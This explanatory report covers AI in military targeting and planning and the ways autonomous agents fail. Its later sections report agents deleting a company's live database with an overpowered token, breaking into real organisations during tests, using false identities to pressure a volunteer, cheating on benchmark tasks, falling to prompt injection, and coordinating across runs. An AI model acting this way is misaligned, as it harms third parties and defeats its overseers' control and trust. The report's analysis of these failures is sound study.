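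The pattern is most likely due to latency, the delay between receiving an image and returning an action. Gemini took 3.5 seconds per decision in the simulator, and the fine-tuned model took 0.6. The radio link to the real drone added more delay. By the time a slow model returned an action, the target was no longer where the image had shown it.

Park and colleagues' results in a second simulator also suggest that latency affects performance. That simulator ran so slowly that the target moved for only about 0.4 seconds of simulated time during a four-second decision. Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth place to second, while the fine-tuned model's success rate fell to 18%. The scenery also differed, so latency may not explain all of the change.

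Delays matter for weapons because a target can move while the system makes a decision. The targets in the real flights moved at 0.15 metres per second, far slower than a person walks, so each covered about half a metre while Gemini made a decision. A truck at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 49 metres in the same time. Even with the small fine-tuned model, which took 0.6 seconds, the truck would cover 8 metres, more than the length of many trucks. The model achieved that speed on a powerful graphics processor of the kind used in data centres. The researchers showed that it would fit in a drone's computer, but did not measure how fast it would run there.

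This scoring method would also make a weapon look more accurate than it is, because a model could declare arrival any number of times without penalty for wrong declarations. In the simulator, the fine-tuned model averaged 12.3 declarations per flight. Since a flight ended at the first correct one, and only 31% of flights succeeded, about one declaration in 40 was correct, compared with about one in four for Gemini. Some of the errors were probably repeats from the same spot. A search drone can try again after an error, but a munition that exploded at its first declaration would usually destroy the wrong thing or nothing.

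Together, these results are strong evidence against the ambitious reading. They suggest that a general-purpose model can soon be useful for planning and coordination, but that the machine it coordinates needs a faster system for the final approach. Fury fits this pattern, with a large model for the plan and smaller ones on the vehicles. Software without a general-purpose model may still do some of the work.

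### Narrow software in weapons

Many weapons already work without a general-purpose model, including Phalanx, Harpy, SPICE-250 and drones with the guidance kits that Auterion agreed to send to Ukraine. Their tasks don't require understanding a sentence or planning a mission with several parts.

In such a job, narrow software can react faster on a cheaper computer, and engineers can test it more thoroughly because it has fewer possible inputs and outputs. Its main disadvantage is that it handles only situations its designers prepared for. A tracker can follow a marked truck but cannot decide to search the next valley when a bridge is down.

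Public reports often don't make clear what kind of software a new weapon uses. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by people. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes robots at Fort Knox that can look for targets and coordinate attacks. Both systems have considerable autonomy, but an engineer could build either with or without a general-purpose model.

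Some companies work on both layers. *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones* (Kahn, 2026) reports that SE3 makes software that lets a drone operate autonomously and software for commanding swarms of drones across a battlefield. If DroneCATS is a good guide, general-purpose models will be more useful in the command software than in the software that steers each drone.

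### Whether to separate commercial and military models

If even some parts of an assistant can serve in a weapon, progress in civilian AI also spreads military capability. Policymakers call technology with both civilian and military uses dual use. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that governments have concentrated on the wrong dual-use danger. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, and Whittaker at Signal, which runs a messaging app. Their argument has five main steps:

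1. Public debate concentrates on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is still hypothetical.
2. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, where mistakes can kill civilians.
3. Developers often train commercial models on personal data, which is also useful for surveillance and for choosing people to attack.
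4. Adversaries can use the same commercial models. Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because attackers can recover some training data or imitate the model just by sending it questions.
5. A military system built on a commercial model gives opponents more ways to attack it, since they can study the public model underneath.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. They also want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training material.

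Their criticism of rules based on computing power is convincing. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few models had reached that level when they made this criticism. The fine-tuning in DroneCATS shows how much training such a limit could miss. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each unit of text or image, so the published settings imply about 10²⁰ operations, around a millionth of the threshold. This estimate excludes the original training of NVIDIA's model.

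The evidence about personal data is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model. The examples show what can happen when an army uses personal data and unreliable predictions to find targets, but not that a commercial chatbot would give an adversary the same ability. The danger also depends on the use, since personal data may help an army find a particular person but a drone looking for a truck does not need any.

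The main reply is that armed forces benefit greatly from civilian progress and would lose that benefit if they had to build everything separately. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues that the United States needs to use AI in defence to stay competitive, according to TechSpot. Scout AI, for example, had 34 employees in April 2026 and had booked $11 million in military contracts in its first year, which is very little for training a large model from scratch. It could build Fury because much larger companies had already paid for the original models. The DroneCATS results suggest that general-purpose models are valuable for military use, since the models with the best general abilities were also the best commanders.

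Horowitz wants armed forces to use AI, but also gives the case for separation some support by warning that it's hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure when similar civilian models still fail at tasks as simple as online shopping. Fury's ability to read a vehicle's documentation, for example, is convenient for its operators, but someone might be able to mislead it by tampering with that documentation.

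An army can partly separate its system from a commercial model by running a copy on its own network and retraining it there. This keeps its questions private and ends its dependence on the supplier's servers. It does not remove faults from the original training, and opponents can still look for weaknesses in the public version. Complete separation would deal with these problems better, but only a few governments could afford it, and a model trained on less data might make more mistakes.

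Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest restricting data instead of software, because the programs and chips in AI systems are too common to control without affecting ordinary computing. That could work for half a million hours of combat footage, which few organisations have, but it would not stop someone from training a small model to fly towards an object, because Park and colleagues did that with public photographs.

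## General-purpose models in military planning and targeting

In the DroneCATS tests, general-purpose models that struggled as pilots often did well as commanders. The best-documented military uses of such models are also in headquarters, where they sort intelligence, draft plans and help officers choose targets.

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends an action, and a person formally decides whether to take it. Such systems are older than language models. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* gives the example of DART, American software from the late 1980s that worked out how to move troops and supplies.

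Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude decision-support systems because a person formally selects the target and orders the attack. The software may search an area, identify a vehicle and put it at the top of a list, but an officer still has to approve the strike. The classification stays the same even if the officer approves everything on the list, and whether such approval amounts to control is a separate question. The technical difference can be small, since connecting the software to a drone and removing the approval step would create an autonomous weapon.

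### Maven and the war with Iran

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. The project's engineers worked with Google at first, and used neural networks to recognise possible targets in surveillance data. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that staff can review possible targets and match them with available weapons.

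Maven could recognise objects before anyone added a language model to it. A model such as Claude adds the ability to summarise reports, answer questions about the data in plain English and help rank a list.

US Central Command said that its forces struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military uses Claude. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes an April order in which three appeal judges wrote that the Department of War had begun using Claude in connection with various military operations in 2024. CNBC reported that Claude supported operations in Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Al Jazeera reported its use in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according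 to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Claude's role in Iran is less certain. A March 2026 Washington Post report based on unnamed sources described Maven and Claude together suggesting hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranking them by importance. The department does not appear to have published how many of the thousand targets came from those suggestions, how many suggestions officers rejected, or how many were wrong.

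A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent much longer than that on each one. A hundred officers working in parallel round the clock would have 2.4 hours per target, and military staffs prepare many of their targets long before a war starts.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network. According to Richard and colleagues, its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Unlike an ordinary database, where an officer has to think of a question first, these agents look for things to report without being asked, much as OpenAI's dots look through a user's connected apps.

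The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and use. The announcement describes the department's plans, but not how well the agents work or how often commanders follow their advice. Rickli and Knappe expect agents to play a growing part in military intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making, but warn that many agentic applications are still experimental and that agents have so far proved rather limited.

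### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, an older Israeli system, rates people instead of vehicles or buildings and is not a general-purpose model. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, which was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data to score most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of those marked had little or no connection to a militant group. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

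The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Lavender's existence is therefore not in doubt, but the claims about its error rate and the quality of the human checks rest on anonymous testimony that the military rejects.

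### Why an accurate classifier can produce a list that is half wrong

The arithmetic in the earlier motorway truck example also applies to a list of targets. The table uses the same rates (99% of targets correctly flagged, 1% of other vehicles wrongly flagged) for 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets.

| | Lawful targets | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
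| Flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 980.1 | 980.2 |

About 20 vehicles are on the list, and half of them shouldn't be there. The seller could still truthfully call the system 99% accurate, because it classifies 990 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. To make 99% of the list correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%.

Continuous scanning can make the list worse, because repeated searches can add false targets as well as real ones. If the system examines the same vehicles ten times, makes independent errors each time and keeps every flag, it will wrongly flag about 95 of the 990 other vehicles at least once. Only about one entry in ten would then be a lawful target. Errors on the same vehicle are seldom independent, so the real number of wrongly flagged vehicles would probably be lower.

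A second source of information helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same error rates checks the 19.8 flagged vehicles, it keeps 9.8 of the lawful targets and only 0.1 of the others, so 99% of the list is correct. This is the best argument for systems such as Maven that combine many kinds of data. The argument fails when both sources make the same mistake, as when a farmer's truck looks like a military one on both camera and radar. A human reviewer who looks only at the image and score that produced the flag also adds little.

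The reported figures for Lavender show the same effect at a larger scale. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the system had mislabelled 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so those 3,700 would be only about 0.16% of the residents who were not militants. A false-alarm rate that sounds very low could therefore still put thousands of people on a target list.

### Anthropic's two limits

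Anthropic supplied the department with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. By January 2026, the usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

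In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

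The department held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. By his later account, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. In November he told CNBC that much of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a model they may not use for their work is a risk to that supply chain. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department in one of the court cases, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology makes operations uncertain when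 it reserves control over lawful uses.

Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court's account of the negotiations.

WFMD reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Going by his statements, the two sides wanted similar things but disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to hold the department to them by contract. That disagreement matters most if the law or the department's policy later changes.

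On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

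### OpenAI's agreement

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It published some of the agreement's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and, after criticism, strengthened the part on surveillance a few days later.

| | Anthropic's policy for the department | What the department asked of Anthropic | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
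| General rule | Many national security uses allowed | All lawful uses | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No limit beyond the law | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No limit beyond the law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
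| Technical controls | None that Anthropic could use to enforce its policy | Not a separate demand | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its security-cleared staff are involved |

OpenAI argued that this protects the same principles better than a usage policy alone, because its engineers keep control of the safeguards. It also said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater".

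The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only where policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so the department keeps much of the freedom it wanted. The technical safeguards could make up for some of this, but outsiders can't check how they work on a classified network.

OpenAI also argued that a model in the cloud could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need software on board. This is a good argument about the final approach to a target, where delays matter most, but it is less convincing about planning. In the Fury demonstration, a large model assigned tasks while smaller ones ran on the vehicles, and a model in the cloud could also assign tasks.

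### Two courts and two rulings

The department used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that the company could not do so. A deployed model does not change on its own, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department can test each new model before using it.

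She also thought the department had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that this law depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a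 contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Lin's findings address the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, which the government had already stopped arguing. They do less to address the worry that the next model might refuse requests, because companies do train models to refuse some requests and the department's tests might not find every refusal. But the evidence that refusals had harmed the government's work was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeal court cited refusals that Anthropic had later resolved. In the San Francisco proceedings, the government repeatedly raised a case involving the Centers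 for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from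 its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeal ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

### Language models in simulated crises

A model that helps with planning might also influence decisions about whether to escalate a conflict. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight fictional countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences before the next day's choices. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each model tested in each of three starting situations: a calm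 one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

The researchers scored each action by severity, with −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and several built up their arms even when the simulation began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare, but one model once justified launching one with the words "We have it! Let's use it." That model, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as a safe assistant, was the most violent of the five.

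Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, stated an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war. The game also simulated accidents, which made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

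The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent's demands, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They often announced one thing and did another. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won most.

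These results may not show how models would behave in real military use. In both studies the model played the head of state, with no advisers, allies, voters or generals who might refuse an order. No lives were at stake, and a model may have identified the situation as a game it was supposed to win. In Payne's study, the models also had many nuclear options, which may have made using one seem normal. Decision-support systems, by contrast, give advice that officers can reject, and most of these systems deal with narrower questions than whether to start a nuclear war.

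Neither study compared its models with people playing the same game, so neither shows that language models are more aggressive than human leaders would be. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts who played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Older OpenAI models broadly agreed with the experts' choices, but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

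The 95% figure is therefore little evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The effect of the deadline is more relevant to military planning, because headquarters routinely work against deadlines. A planning tool that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline might give quite different advice when its users have an hour to decide.

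## What goes wrong when a general-purpose model acts on its own

An officer can ignore bad advice from a planning model, but when a model's output goes straight to a tool, a mistake can change a file or a bank balance, or destroy a vehicle, before anyone reads the output. Most failures that researchers and companies documented in 2025 and 2026 fall into one or more of five categories: errors that add up over many steps, goals stated incompletely, actions beyond the agent's authority, prompt injection, and agents that influence one another.

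### Errors that add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable would do so 90% of the time. On an eight-step task like rebooking a flight, their success rates would be much closer, at 92% and 99%.

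Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find the longest task, in steps, that an agent can finish with a given probability of success, *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (*H*). At 99.9%, *H* is about 693 steps. That gain of less than one percentage point might barely show up on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

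The formula simplifies by assuming that every step is equally reliable and that one error ruins the task. In practice, reliability varies from step to step, and an agent that notices an error can sometimes repair it, as the flight assistant did when the free seat disappeared. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of those errors, it completes a 100-step task 61% of the time instead of 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

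Small models repair far fewer than that. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B on two tests of multi-step tool use, with a larger model as judge. The agent made errors in 79% of its attempts on one test and 96% on the other, and later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. Repair is also harder without outside information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that models asked to check their own reasoning don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison from the survey, the strongest model corrected a smaller share of its errors than the weakest did, perhaps because the few it made were the hard ones. The airline's error message helped the flight assistant, but if the assistant had booked the right flight for the wrong week, the website would have returned a confirmation code as usual.

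A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without written reasoning, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned in writing before answering did not.

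An experiment at Microsoft shows how this kind of damage builds up in office work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second reversed the first. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. The table gives the average score for how much of the original survived with the three best models. The last column gives the score calculated by assuming that every pair of edits did the same proportional damage as the first.

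| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% | 56% |

The models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The loss grew more slowly than it would have if each edit had removed the same share of the remaining content, which may be partly because the edits repeated and content already lost could not be lost again. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors, which a user who skimmed the result could easily miss. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled almost without loss.

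The test was harsh in one respect, because each edit began in a new session and the model had no record of its earlier work. But the four models that tried basic tools for reading files and running code scored a further 6 points lower with them, on average.

### A 17-hour horizon and a 3-hour horizon

Reliability also depends on how long a task is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the Californian research group METR updates with new measurements, gives each agent a 50% time horizon, the length of task it would have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish such tasks faster than people do.

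For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is about 17.4 hours and the 80% horizon about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took both from METR's data file. So an employer who can accept failure half the time could give this agent tasks more than five times as long as one who can accept it only one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 8.5 to 55.1 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.6 to 6.7 hours for the 80% horizon, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. The tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, with clear criteria for success, so the horizons may be shorter in messier work.

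The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant rate of failure would produce. Ord (2025) proposed such a rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which would make the 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent that has got a long way is probably working on a task it can do. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

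A falling risk is good for very long tasks but bad for anyone who needs high reliability on short ones. If *T* is the 50% horizon, Hamilton's curve gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

A constant failure rate means *k* = 1, but estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. For a 17.4-hour horizon, the longest task with a 99% chance of success would take a person about 15 minutes if *k* is 1 and about one minute if *k* is 0.6. Another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An army or a bank that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from the headline figure how much it can safely delegate.

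METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. This progress has therefore weakened the simplest version of the compounding-errors argument, but the gap between the horizons remains.

### Goals stated incompletely

A passenger who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon probably doesn't want two changes and a night in an airport. People leave such conditions out because another person would infer them. An agent may infer many of them too, but a developer cannot list them all, and training and testing usually rely on something measurable, such as a price or a test score. The more thoroughly an agent searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find a way of getting one that nobody wanted. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls it specification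 drift when optimising a metric diverges from the intended objective. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for agents acting in ways nobody sanctioned.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks, so its 50% horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, so cheating may also inflate other long horizons.

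Sometimes agents fail because their instructions are incomplete. Metavert also describes agents that lost marks in a test even though they had aimed for exactly the score they were told to reach. But a model may also take a shortcut even though it can state, when asked, that its user would object. Adding conditions to the instructions helps when they are incomplete, but may do little when the model can already identify the objection.

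### Actions beyond the agent's authority

An agent's access often exceeds its authority, because its tools and passwords let it do more than its principal has allowed.

The American start-up PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, discovered such a gap in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held the firm's live customer data and recent backups. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and the company had not realised the token allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

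PocketOS eventually got the data back. TechYes warns that part of the account comes from the chatbot's own explanation, which is weak evidence because a model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The deletion itself is not in doubt. The model's bad decision led to it only because the token was too powerful and the provider let a single request delete the backups along with the data.

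Three groups that test the most capable models reported more serious cases in the summer of 2026. The first was OpenAI. From 11 to 13 July, agents it was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had reasoned and collaborated.

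Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave the fullest public account of such a case in August. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a security challenge in a simulated network, over a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it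 depended on people's vigilance.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. Several conditions limit how far the result applies to ordinary use.

| Condition in AISI's test | What it limits |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking | The public versions have those filters |
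| AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access | The agents did not break out of a sealed environment |
| Faulty instructions in some runs implied that no permitted solution existed | Those runs pushed agents towards forbidden ones, though some agents misbehaved in runs without this fault |
| Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone | A clear prohibition might have prevented some actions |
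| An agent may have taken the people for part of the exercise | AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real |

The counts do not give a reliable rate either. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but most of its actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The test shows that agents can behave this way without being ordered to deceive anyone, but not how often a customer's agent would.

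### Prompt injection

The loop that makes an agent useful also gives strangers a way to influence it. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page or email in one input. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels, but no fixed rule of the kind ordinary software can enforce stops it from obeying a command in the page or email. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction.

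*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in mid-2025. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions, which could cause Copilot to send confidential data to an outsider. The user did not have to click on anything, and the attacker did not need a stolen password because Copilot already had permission to read the confidential files. Security researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

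Chhabra and colleagues also cite a study in which 94% of the language-model agents tested were vulnerable to at least one prompt-injection attack, and another in which attackers who adapted their text to each of eight defences succeeded about half the time. Both studies tested older systems, and laboratory results don't show how often criminals succeed.

A machine with a camera can read such text from a sign or a screen. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems that use general-purpose models. They point out that an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller if the model will issue the desired command after reading the attacker's text. Narrow software such as Harpy's radar matching cannot follow written instructions, although a decoy transmitter might fool it.

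### Agents that influence one another

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so the second agent can record a false statement from the first as established fact. Agents that run on the same model also tend to share weaknesses, so a second one may approve an error that a person or a different program would have caught. In the study that Chhabra and colleagues cite, every agent tested would carry out some harmful request if it came from another agent, including agents that resisted the same kind of attack in other forms.

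Agents also influenced one another in AISI's test. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. Because this information was on a public website, an agent could influence others without a direct connection to them, even after it had been stopped.

The agents had the same task and probably similar training, so they may have cooperated simply because that was the most effective way to complete it. The case therefore doesn't establish that agents form groups with aims of their own. The practical problem for AISI was that runs it had set up as separate had come to depend on one another.

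### Whether narrow harmful training changes a model broadly

The failures described so far can occur in a carefully trained model. A separate concern is that training a model further for one harmful job could change how it behaves in others.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When the researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should rule over people. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

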